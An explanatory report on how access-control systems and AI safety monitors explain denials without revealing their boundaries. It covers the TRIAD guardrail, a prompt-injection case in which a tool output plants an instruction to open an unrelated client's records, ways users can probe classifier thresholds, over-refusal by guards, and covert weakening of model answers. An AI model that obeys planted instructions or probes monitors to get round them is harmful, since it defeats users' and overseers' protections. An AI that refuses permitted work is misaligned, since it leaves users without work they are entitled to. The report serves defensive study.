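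For a fixed order of questions, every policy has exactly one fully simplified diagram, so a program can test whether two policies are equivalent by comparing their diagrams. The order can greatly affect the diagram's size. For example, if a policy permits access when both conditions in at least one of ten pairs hold, the diagram needs 20 boxes when the two questions about each pair are consecutive, but 2,046 when the questions about all ten first conditions come before those about the second conditions.

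### Finding the cheapest change

Each path to "permit" describes a way to get access. To find a remedy, a program gives each possible change a weight and looks for the path with the lowest total. The weights should reflect how hard the changes are for the user. In the archive example, waiting for office hours could have a weight of 10, having a flag removed 60, and becoming a manager 80.

Ana is a clerk whose account is not flagged, and she tries to open the archive at 20:00. The program can work upwards from "permit":

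- From question 3, she needs no change, so the cost is 0.
- From question 2, she has to wait until morning, so the cost is 10.
- From question 1, she could become a manager for 80 or remain a clerk for the 10 already found, so the cost is 10.

The remedy is to come back at 8:00. The program computes one number per box, so the search is fast even for a large policy if the diagram is compact.

*EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) applies a similar search to policies whose conditions can have more than two values, such as department or clearance level. By default, it gives changes to circumstances such as time a weight of up to 40, changes to user attributes 50 to 90, and changes to attributes of the protected object 80 to 100. In its worked example, the policy admits managers in the personnel department only if they have low clearance, so it refuses one with medium clearance. One search method,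 which stops at the first remedy it finds instead of looking for the one with the lowest weight, produces the suggestion that she lower her clearance. This is correct under the policy but probably points to a mistake in it, so the suggestion would be more useful to an administrator than to the manager.

Finding a way around a denial becomes much harder if actions interact with duties that users still have to fulfil. *Failure Feedback for User Obligation Systems* (2010) shows that the problem is then PSPACE-hard in general, making it at least as hard as model checking. A planning program still often found remedies in medium-sized cases, particularly when a few steps were enough. The researchers chose to offer remedies instead of causes partly for privacy reasons.

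### What the meta-policy can and cannot hide

The archive's meta-policy lets all staff see the conditions on role and time, but lets only the security team see the flag. Ben, another clerk, tries to open the archive at 11:00 while his account is flagged.

| User | Situation | Cheapest change | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clerk, 20:00, not flagged | Wait for office hours | "You can open the archive from 8:00." |
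| Ben | Clerk, 11:00, flagged | Have the flag removed | "Access denied. Contact the help desk." |

Every path to "permit" goes through question 3, so the system has no remedy it is allowed to offer Ben. If a member of the security team looks up the same denial, the system can show them the flag.

Ben may still work out that something is wrong, because he knows that clerks can normally open the archive at 11:00. The refusal reveals that there is a further condition, much as the database auditor's refusals revealed data. Careful wording can't prevent this, so the operator can only make the refusal ambiguous, for example by using the same message when the archive is locked for a backup or an account has expired.

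Carla, a clerk with a flagged account, is a more awkward case. She tries at 20:00. If the system leaves out the confidential condition and sends her the message Ana got, the message is false, because the system will refuse her again at 8:00. If it sends her the message Ben got, anyone who knows what unflagged clerks receive at that hour can infer that her account is flagged.

The monitor can compose the message from the visible conditions alone: "Clerks can open the archive from 8:00 to 18:00, but other conditions may apply." Ana and Carla then receive the same true statement, which someone who knew nothing about flags could have predicted. That predictability is the test for a simulatable auditor, applied here to the wording of a refusal. Ana loses a little because the message no longer promises that she can get in, and Carla learns nothing about flags until morning.

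Chowdary and Sural are more cautious. Their meta-policy gives each attribute a visibility between 0 and 1 for each kind of reader. The algorithm printed in their paper never searches past an attribute with visibility 0, even if the user already meets the condition on that attribute. In the archive example, neither Ana nor Carla would get a remedy. The algorithm treats every visibility above 0 the same.

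Telling users why a request was denied is sometimes safer than telling them what would get it approved. The diagram refused Carla at question 2, before it reached the flag, so the explanation "clerks cannot open the archive at this hour" is true and does not depend on the flag. This works only because the flag comes last. If the flag came first, the system would have refused her there, and an explanation based on the path through the diagram would have revealed it. An operator who generates explanations this way should therefore put confidential questions last, even if another order gives a smaller diagram.

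### TRIAD: reasons that an agent can act on

An AI agent can change its plan as soon as it receives a reason for a denial. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIAD, which was built for cases where a harmful instruction is mixed into a harmless task, as in prompt injection. Stopping the agent would block the attack but also leave the user's task unfinished.

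TRIAD's checker, Tri-Guard, is a language model with 9 billion parameters. It has no formal specification and learned its judgements from examples annotated by a larger model, so it can misjudge an action in ways that a monitor such as MonPoly can't. Before each action, it reads the task, the history, the available tools and the agent's plan. It then writes a short analysis and makes one of three decisions:

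- "Proceed" lets the action run.
- "Update" puts the analysis into the agent's context and asks for a new plan, which Tri-Guard checks in turn. The agent gets at most three attempts.
- "Refuse" has the agent write a refusal and ends the task.

In an example on the project page for *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, a user asks an agent to review a merger's legal implications. A tool's output contains a planted instruction to open an unrelated client's records, and the agent prepares to obey. Tri-Guard identifies the planted instruction, explains that the client's records have nothing to do with the merger, and recommends continuing with the legal review and compliance tools. The agent drops the records request, calls the compliance checker and completes the task.

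For the main test, Sun and colleagues combined 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacker instructions and ran them on four agent models. The attacker's text was either in the user's request or in a tool's output, and the table averages the two settings. Its middle row gives results for the same model as Tri-Guard, but without the special training.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Refusals |
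|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| TRIAD with the untrained model | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained model blocked more attacks but completed fewer than half as many tasks. In a similar merger case on the project page, it also identified the planted instruction and explained the problem accurately, but it chose "refuse", so the agent never had a chance to use the explanation. In Tri-Guard's case, the agent could complete the task because it received both a reason and permission to try again. The figures in the table don't show the effect of each separately.

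A comparison between TRIAD and ToolSafe, an earlier system, gives slightly better evidence of the value of specific reasons. After a risky tool call, ToolSafe gives the agent a generic hint, such as "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls". When a tool's output contained the attacker's text, the three agents tested with both systems completed 10 to 16 per cent of user tasks under ToolSafe and 62 to 81 per cent under TRIAD. But ToolSafe also uses a different checking model, which may flag calls more readily, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

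The benefit also depends on the agent. Compared with no guardrail, TRIAD raised task completion under the same kind of attack from 36.4 to 81.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 70.4 to 72.8 per cent for GPT-5.1. A capable agent may need little help to stay on task, though TRIAD still cut successful attacks on GPT-5.1 from 27.4 to 11.4 per cent. The tools were simulated, so a completed task does not mean that anyone received a usable legal review.

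Tri-Guard gives the agent an explanation with each "update" decision, and 93.4 per cent of 1,885 such decisions led to "proceed" or "refuse" after a single revision. The explanation reveals a good deal about what Tri-Guard flags, but mainly to the agent, because the author of a planted email normally can't read the agent's context. If the user is the attacker, though, the agent may pass the explanation on when it refuses. The experiments do not measure how much that would help the attacker, because the attack texts were fixed in advance and could not be adapted to the feedback.

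### The decision certificate

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes a format for explaining an intervention without revealing the detection method. The monitor it describes scores a whole conversation, because messages that look harmless individually can be harmful together. The score combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, the total amount of sensitive information the answers have disclosed, and whether the model has become less inclined to refuse. If the score passes a threshold, the system can issue a warning, record the session or apply a stricter policy.

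The explanation is a decision certificate, a structured record that names the signals that contributed most to the decision and summarizes the relevant parts of the conversation. It is supposed to leave out thresholds and signal definitions. The system fills it in from the signals' values instead of asking a language model to write a justification, so the reason given is at least not invented.

The certificate is only a proposal. Mishra and colleagues give one example, list explainable intervention as an open problem, and state that their work involves no data from human subjects. It is therefore unknown whether a certificate would help a user continue or appeal.

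Their example also discloses more than the design intends. It shows that an overall score of 0.61 led to a mild warning, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.61, and a certificate with a lower score would narrow the range further. It also lists "Project Orion" as a newly mentioned name and classes it as confidential, which a user may not have known. Both details are reasonable for an auditor to see. For a user, the operator could remove the numbers and the classification and keep the general reason, that the conversation had moved from planning towards sensitive details. Mishra and colleagues describe one certificate for users, auditors and reviewers, and leave open what each should see.

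Another problem is that the example shows each signal's contribution to a simple weighted sum, which the researchers themselves consider a poor detector. Its AUROC was about 0.60 on the first version of their benchmark, meaning that a random harmful conversation scored higher than a random harmless one about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. They recommend a small neural network instead, which needs a separate method to estimate what each signal contributed. If a system used the network but explained its denials with the weighted sum, users would receive a clear account of a calculation that did not decide their case.

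### Four levels of feedback

None of these experiments varies only the amount of explanation on the same tasks, so the gains in the table below are based partly on reasoning. The table uses the earlier deletion rule, which has a hidden limit of 24 hours on an approval's age. An agent has tried to delete `draft` with an approval that is 30 hours old, and it knows that the limit is a whole number of hours from 1 to 1,024.

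| Level | Message | Gain in task completion | Gain for an appeal | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Refused" | Little: the agent has to guess what to change | The user can only ask for another look | If age was the reason, the limit is at most 30 hours |
| Fixed category | "Problem with the approval" | The agent knows where to look | The user can dispute that category | The approval was the reason, so the limit is at most 30 hours |
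| Remedy | "Request a new approval for this file" | The agent can finish after one more step | The user can show that a valid approval exists | A new approval would be enough; the limit could still be any of 30 values |
| Full rule | "The approval must be for this file and less than 24 hours old" | The agent can also plan later deletions | The user can check the dates against the rule | The exact limit |

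The remedy works best here because it gives the agent everything it needs for this deletion and reveals almost nothing about the number, provided the operator chooses the remedy carefully. The smallest change that turns a refusal into permission always ends at the boundary, so a search for it would suggest an approval just under 24 hours old and reveal the limit. An operator who wants to hide a number should suggest a change that ends well inside the permitted range. This isn't possible with yes-or-no conditions, such as a manager's role, because the remedy discloses the condition itself.

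More disclosure doesn't always help an AI agent. In the ContrAgent test, the agent completed fewer permitted tasks when its instructions included the whole written procedure than when it received one explanation at a time. Of the three levels of disclosure that give any reason, a fixed category reveals the least, but only if the categories are broad. A category that covers a single hidden condition, such as "account under investigation", reveals as much as a full explanation.

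Someone who appeals a denial may believe that the system has its facts wrong, so they need to know which facts it used. If a colleague approved the deletion by telephone and nobody recorded it, the user can't find the mistake by reading the full rule. They can find it if they are told that the latest recorded approval for `draft` is 30 hours old. If they already knew the approval's age, this tells them nothing more about the limit. Operators can often supply such facts at any of the four levels, unless the facts are confidential, as Ben's flag is. An appeal is only useful to Ben if it goes to someone who can see the flag and has the authority to remove it. Where the law requires reasons, the operator may have to give him some.

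## AI services that block or switch models when a monitor fires

Companies that offer language models to the public have to decide what to tell users when a monitor stops a request. Most of these monitors are classifiers, models trained on examples to sort text into categories. They check for requests that might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, and no known temporal formula identifies such requests. When a classifier fires, the company may refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model.

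### From a written constitution to a score

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English about permitted and forbidden content. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid purifying restricted chemicals. The team turns the constitution into a classifier in four steps.

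1. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover the categories, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and another model invents attempts to disguise the forbidden questions.
3. The team adds harmless text from outside contractors, so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like.
4. The team trains a language model on the labelled examples.

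To cover a new danger, the team edits the constitution, generates new examples and trains again.

The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. As the answer streams to the user, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In one test, the classifier fired correctly, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through before the answer stopped, which was too late.

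In automated tests, the model refused over 95 per cent of disguised harmful requests with classifiers, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute used for each answer by 23.7 per cent.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Without the question, a reader cannot tell whether "Heat it gently and stir for an hour" is about a sauce or a restricted chemical.

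Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the final system has two stages. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the model computes internally anyway, so it costs almost nothing. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

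z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a logit, a score that is zero when harm is as likely as not and rises with the probability of harm. With invented scores of 2 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, the final score is 0.65, or a probability of about 66 per cent. The service would stop this answer if its threshold were 50 per cent, but let it continue if the threshold were 80 per cent.

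*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade with two thresholds for Google's model. Setting the thresholds further apart sends more exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

Anthropic's probe uses a running average of its scores so that a single odd word does not stop an answer. The system has to store only one number between tokens.

Training the probe is harder than it sounds, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two training exchanges begin identically and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 per cent on the shared beginning, although that part is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position t in proportion to

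exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that position and τ is a constant. Positions that look harmless get very little weight, so the probe can score the beginning low and wait for harmful content to appear. In an exchange labelled harmless, a confident alarm gets a large weight, because one false alarm would cut off the rest of the answer.

The team tested the final system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage.

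| System | Computing cost, with the older pair as 100% | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but the table gives a fairer comparison. Their own version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, and two of the intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one. The final system improves much more on running costs. It also held up best in testing, with one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts by paid testers.

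The refusal rate on ordinary traffic can differ slightly from the rate at which the monitor fires on harmless requests, because some of the refused requests may be harmful. It also doesn't show what share of alarms are false, because that depends on how rare harm is. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, 98 per cent of the final system's alarms would be false even if it caught every harmful exchange.

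### How a score differs from a temporal verdict

When MonPoly reports a violation, the verdict follows from the formula and the log, so any other correct monitor would report the same violation. Two classifiers trained on the same constitution, however, can disagree. Cunningham and colleagues combine a probe with a separate classifier, and the combination performs better than either alone because the two make partly different mistakes.

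A temporal monitor reports a violation in an unfinished trace only once the violation is certain, whereas a classifier that stops an answer halfway has only predicted that the answer is harmful. The classifier therefore lacks the impartiality that Leucker and Schallhart require of a monitor. A score below the threshold is roughly equivalent to an "undecided" verdict, since the answer continues.

For disclosure, the most important difference between the deletion rule and a constitution is where the boundary lies. The deletion rule states its boundary, including the 24 hours. A constitution describes only what the company wants, while the actual boundary depends on the classifier's millions of learned numbers and on the threshold. Sharma and colleagues printed their full constitutions, but readers can't tell from them whether a borderline question would pass, and even Anthropic has to run the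 classifier to find out.

Teams choose the classifier's threshold by its effects. For several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This makes the systems comparable, but it doesn't give a user a specific reason such as "your approval is six hours too old". A company can name the category that triggered the monitor (the fixed-category level of explanation in the deletion example), but it can't identify the clause that decided the case.

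### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. Signs of acute distress would trigger the switch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*.

By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the router, and users had noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He described a broader trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics", and said the switch applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, so they had to suspect a switch before they could find out about it.

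Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) reports that many paying customers objected to being switched to a more cautious model without notice or consent. According to dev.ua, they could not turn the switching off.

In October, OpenAI (2025) said it would now send sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond faster, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning. Later that month, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the company had also improved the default model's responses to distress, reducing those that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. Both changes may have improved the answers, but neither addresses the complaint that people didn't know which model had written them.

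### Cyber requests to GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it kept the riskier cybersecurity uses behind extra safeguards, including a programme for vetted professionals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. It warns that the classifiers may also flag legitimate security work, and even work unrelated to security.

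OpenAI began switching models before most users could see a notice. When it wrote that page, only the latest test version of its command-line tool displayed one, and the company promised notices in its other products within days. Users could see which model had answered in the logs of the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. In the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, users reported finding GPT-5.2 in their logs, and one reported being switched again despite having verified their identity. A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, objected that users no longer really chose their model. Forum posts are weak evidence of how often this happened, but OpenAI's page confirms both the rerouting and the late notices.

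OpenAI's remedy for wrongly flagged users was *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a programme that lets people regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity, which means giving up some privacy. The company also planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, users saw a notice in the product by April, but repeated flags could still lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests. He also found dozens of reported false positives.

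Rerouting a whole account reveals less about the monitor's boundary than rerouting one request, because the user can't tell which request triggered the monitor. Reporting only once a day whether an agent broke a rule has a similar effect. But rerouting the account also moves all of its harmless work to a weaker model.

### Claude Fable 5, with and without notice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists three triggers for a fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback and reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5 per cent of sessions.

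A fourth safeguard, against work on building frontier language models, operated without notifying users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original description from the system card, the model's safety document. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal computations. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

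Researchers objected within hours. Their main complaint, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, was that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Some critics also objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it.

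Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and those sent through the API would return a reason. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms the change on 11 June.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June after a temporary suspension of the model, announced a stricter cyber classifier that would flag more harmless coding requests. It also said that Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

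Anthropic later narrowed the range of biology questions that trigger a model switch. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the team rewrote the constitution to permit more harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Questions about lab results and symptoms should now mostly get through, while questions about virology and drug design still trigger a switch, which now goes to the newer Opus 5.

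According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users now see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check files, web results and everything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

Developers get more detail. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a response that includes a category, such as `cyber` or `bio`, and a short explanation, though some refusals have no category. After a conversation falls back to the weaker model, the system may send later requests straight to that model for about an hour. Responses to those requests contain no handoff marker because no model declined them, so developers have to check the model field to see which model answered.

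Services running newer models use both switching and blocking. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists fallbacks to another model for cybersecurity, biology and frontier model development. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of switching models.

### Visible blocks and silent switches

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for initially hiding the fourth safeguard. The company argues that a visible safeguard has to be robust because outsiders can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. It says it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic now calls the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

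The argument has some force. A user who sees the switch learns that the monitor fired, and learning this once can be enough for someone who wants help with a single task. Visible switches can also hurt users who have done nothing wrong, because a company that expects probing has a reason to widen its safety margin, and people whose harmless requests fall inside that margin lose the stronger model.

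Anthropic normally doesn't bill for a refusal that comes before any output, but it does for refusals related to biology, distillation and frontier model development, to make coordinated attacks harder. The charge makes probing more expensive, but users who are wrongly flagged also pay it. Anthropic limits it to the categories where it measures the fewest false positives.

A silent downgrade discloses less than a visible block or switch, because models give poor answers for many reasons and one bad answer is weak evidence that a monitor fired. The same uncertainty harms honest users. An engineer who received a weakened answer about training infrastructure might spend days looking for a mistake in their own code. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on such tasks would underestimate the model and might publish the wrong score.

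Secrecy also makes the classifier harder to correct, because people can't report a false positive they don't know about. No outsider could have checked Anthropic's claim that the hidden safeguard produced very few false positives. Agent-C's silent retries do not mislead in the way a silent model switch does, because they leave the agent's model unchanged, while a switch changes the service the user chose and may have paid for.

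Companies could name the model that answered without saying why it was chosen. If a service switches models only for safety, users can tell from the name that the monitor fired. A switch in ChatGPT is more ambiguous, because OpenAI also moves conversations to reasoning models when they need more thought. This ambiguity makes it a little harder to work out what triggers the monitor, and users still know which model wrote the answer.

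A notice makes an appeal possible, but the company still has to provide a way to appeal. Fable 5's users can edit the request, send it to another model or report a mistake, and some security professionals and biologists can apply for verified access. These options are useful, but none of them is a review of the individual decision. A notice that gives only a category name may also fail to satisfy a law that requires a statement of reasons.

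### What the companies publish

| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Trigger categories with examples; the constitutions of Anthropic's 2025 research system | The constitution behind Fable 5's revised biology classifier |
| Scoring | Anthropic's two-stage design and the weights 0.55 and 0.45 | The probe's learned weights and the thresholds in production |
| Errors | Refusal and fallback rates; the 85 per cent drop in biology fallbacks | The share of alarms that are false |
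| Accounts and routing | The model that answered; the existence of verification programmes | The "defined thresholds" at which OpenAI restricts access; the "account trust signals" Anthropic uses for Opus 5; Anthropic's full table of default fallback routes |

The published rates are hard to compare because they use different units. Anthropic reports refusals per query for Sonnet 4.5 and fallbacks per session for Fable 5. If a session had 100 independent requests and the monitor fired on 0.05 per cent of requests, it would fire at least once in 4.9 per cent of sessions. The two models have different classifiers, so this does not explain the Fable 5 figure, but it shows how much the choice of unit can change the rate. A biologist also can't work out how many fallbacks remain from an 85 per cent drop alone.

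Account trust signals make the boundary harder to infer, because two people may get different results for the same request. They also make mistakes harder to contest, because a user whose request fails while a colleague's identical one succeeds can't tell whether the classifier misread the text or the company distrusts the account.

Companies have a plausible reason to withhold exact signals, and Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details for security. Keeping the threshold secret protects less than keeping the deletion rule's 24 hours secret, because outsiders can't compute the score to compare with the threshold. An attacker would learn almost nothing about any particular request from the share of false alarms, but users would learn how often a flag is a mistake, which is what they most need to know when deciding whether to contest one.

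## When the checked system studies the check: diesel engines and AI test agents

AI companies keep their classifiers' thresholds secret because they expect some users to adapt to them. Car exhaust tests show what can happen when the party being checked knows the whole test in advance.

### A test that anyone could look up

Before selling a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer must show that it meets limits on exhaust gases. In the main laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. *Appendix I to Part 86* of the US federal regulations (eCFR) lists the required speed for every second of the city driving schedule, from 0 to 1,372. The car stands still for 20 seconds, reaches 3.0 miles per hour at second 21 and peaks at 56.7 miles per hour after four minutes. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Dynamometer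 Drive Schedules*, the Federal Test Procedure consists of this schedule, a ten-minute pause and a repeat of the first 505 seconds. The full test takes about 41 minutes.

Publishing such a schedule lets different laboratories compare their results and lets a manufacturer find out whether a car will pass before submitting it. But the regulators had published both the limit on emissions and the exact conditions under which they would measure them.

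Volkswagen's engine software inferred from signals such as speed and steering wheel position whether a car was undergoing an official test. Christopher Grundler, who ran EPA's transport office, described the software at an October 2015 hearing, and the U.S. House of Representatives published the transcript. When the software detected a test, the emissions controls worked fully. In normal driving, it turned them off or weakened them, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to ground-level ozone and are linked to asthma attacks. EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen's American chief confirmed at the hearing that about 11 million were affected worldwide. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* also lists later models, including Audis up to model year 2016.

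American law calls such software a defeat device. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing on “Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations”* (2015), a staff memo for the same hearing, quotes the definition. A device that adjusts the emissions controls is a defeat device if it makes them less effective under conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. There are four exceptions:

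- The official test substantially includes those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device to prevent damage or an accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device is only for emergency vehicles.

Manufacturers also had to list every device that adjusts the controls and explain why it was not a defeat device.

The ban and the test schedule were therefore both public, but the ban covered all normal driving, while the laboratory recorded only the published cycle. A car could pass every official test and still violate the ban, and repeating the test would never have revealed the violation.

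### How outsiders found the gap

In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of two Volkswagen cars on real roads. They did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group. One congressman at the hearing put the project's budget at $50,000 to $70,000, while Grundler's office had about $100 million a year. Grundler acknowledged that his agency had missed the cheating.

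Regulators waited another 16 months for an explanation. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software repair. California's regulator began testing repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road in May 2015 and found little improvement. In August, California and EPA told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 models until it explained the emissions, and on 3 September the company admitted what it had done. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced the formal allegations later that month.

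The university's researchers could tell that emissions were over the limit because the limit was public. If EPA had kept it secret to prevent gaming, the researchers would have had nothing to compare their measurement to. A hidden rule is harder for the monitored party to game, but it also stops outsiders from noticing violations that the official monitor misses.

### A public limit and an unannounced test

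*EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), a letter to car manufacturers dated 25 September, announced extra tests for defeat devices. It relied on an existing regulation that lets EPA test any vehicle under any conditions reasonably expected in normal use. The letter warned manufacturers to expect delays and additional mileage on their test cars, but it did not name any new driving cycles. Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* quotes Grundler on the new tests: "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are."

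At the hearing, Grundler gave only an outline of the tests. EPA would combine the standard cycles with other laboratory tests and road measurements, starting with diesel cars. When a congressman asked for details of the procedures and results, Grundler agreed to give them to the committee. He was withholding the details from the manufacturers being tested, not from the politicians who oversaw the agency. The emissions limit itself stayed public.

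Grundler also said that EPA did not need to search 100 million lines of code for a defeat device. It could treat the car as a black box, test it in unpredictable ways and measure the exhaust. A short calculation shows how well this can work. Let s be the share of normal driving conditions in which a car breaks the limit, and suppose that EPA picks n test conditions at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is

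1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Volkswagen's software raised emissions in nearly all normal driving, so one or two random tests would probably have exposed it. If such software acted in only 10 per cent of conditions, 20 random tests would find it about 88 per cent of the time.

EPA could publish the full list of possible conditions without changing this result, as long as nobody outside the agency knows in advance which ones it will pick. EPA's choice only has to stay secret until the test is over. The 24-hour limit in the deletion rule has to stay secret for longer, because an agent that learns the number can use it for every later deletion. The calculation assumes that the car can't distinguish a test from an ordinary trip by some other sign.

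### Europe's published road test

According to *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), European regulators replaced the old laboratory test with a more realistic one, but it still covers only one driving scenario. They therefore added Real Driving Emissions tests on public roads. The rules for these tests are public too, but they define a range of acceptable trips instead of a speed for each second.

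*RTLola on Board* (2021) presents LolaDrives, a phone app that monitors such a trip. Its researchers wrote the road-test rules in RTLola, a specification language for streams of data. An RTLola monitor receives input streams, such as the car's speed, and computes further streams from them, such as the distance driven in towns so far. A trigger fires when a stream meets a stated condition. A simplified version of the European rules looks like this:

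| Stream that the monitor computes | Condition |
|---|---|
| Time since the start of the trip | Between 90 and 120 minutes at the end |
| Share of the distance driven at up to 60 km/h ("urban") | 29 to 44 per cent |
| Share driven at 60 to 90 km/h ("rural") | 23 to 43 per cent |
| Share driven above 90 km/h ("motorway") | 23 to 43 per cent |
| Nitrogen oxides per kilometre | At most the legal limit multiplied by a tolerance factor |

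The first four conditions decide whether the trip counts as a test, and the last decides whether the car passes. The specification therefore has the form

valid trip → emissions within the limit

When the road tests began to count for approval, the limit for a new diesel car was 80 milligrams per kilometre, and a factor of 2.1 raised the allowance on the road to 168 milligrams. Suppose a car emits 300 milligrams per kilometre on a trip that is only 20 per cent urban. The trip is not yet valid, so the correct verdict is "undecided" rather than "failed". The car can still fail if the driver adds enough town driving within the two hours to make the trip valid.

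Here the published rule helps the person checking. To complete a valid trip, a car owner needs to know what is still missing, such as ten more minutes on the motorway, and the LolaDrives app can show this during the drive. *Software Doping Analysis* describes the app as making low-cost road tests accessible to everyone. This makes it more likely that an outsider will notice the next time a car's emissions differ between the laboratory and the road. An owner's reading is still weaker evidence than an official one. The app takes its data from the car's diagnostic socket, so the manufacturer's own electronics supply part of the trace.

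So many different trips are valid that a car can't detect a road test by comparing its speed with a table. But valid trips must stay within a set range of conditions, and a manufacturer that knows the limits could still relax the emissions controls outside them, for example at very high speeds or low temperatures.

The theory of software doping deals with this problem. (Software is "doped" if its maker has given it behaviour that serves the maker against the interests of users or society.) *Software Doping Analysis* describes the theory as a formal basis for extending emissions requirements beyond narrow laboratory conditions. One version of the requirement compares a standard run, with input i and output o, with another run, with input i′ and output o′:

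if distance(i, i′) ≤ κ₁, then distance(o, o′) ≤ κ₂

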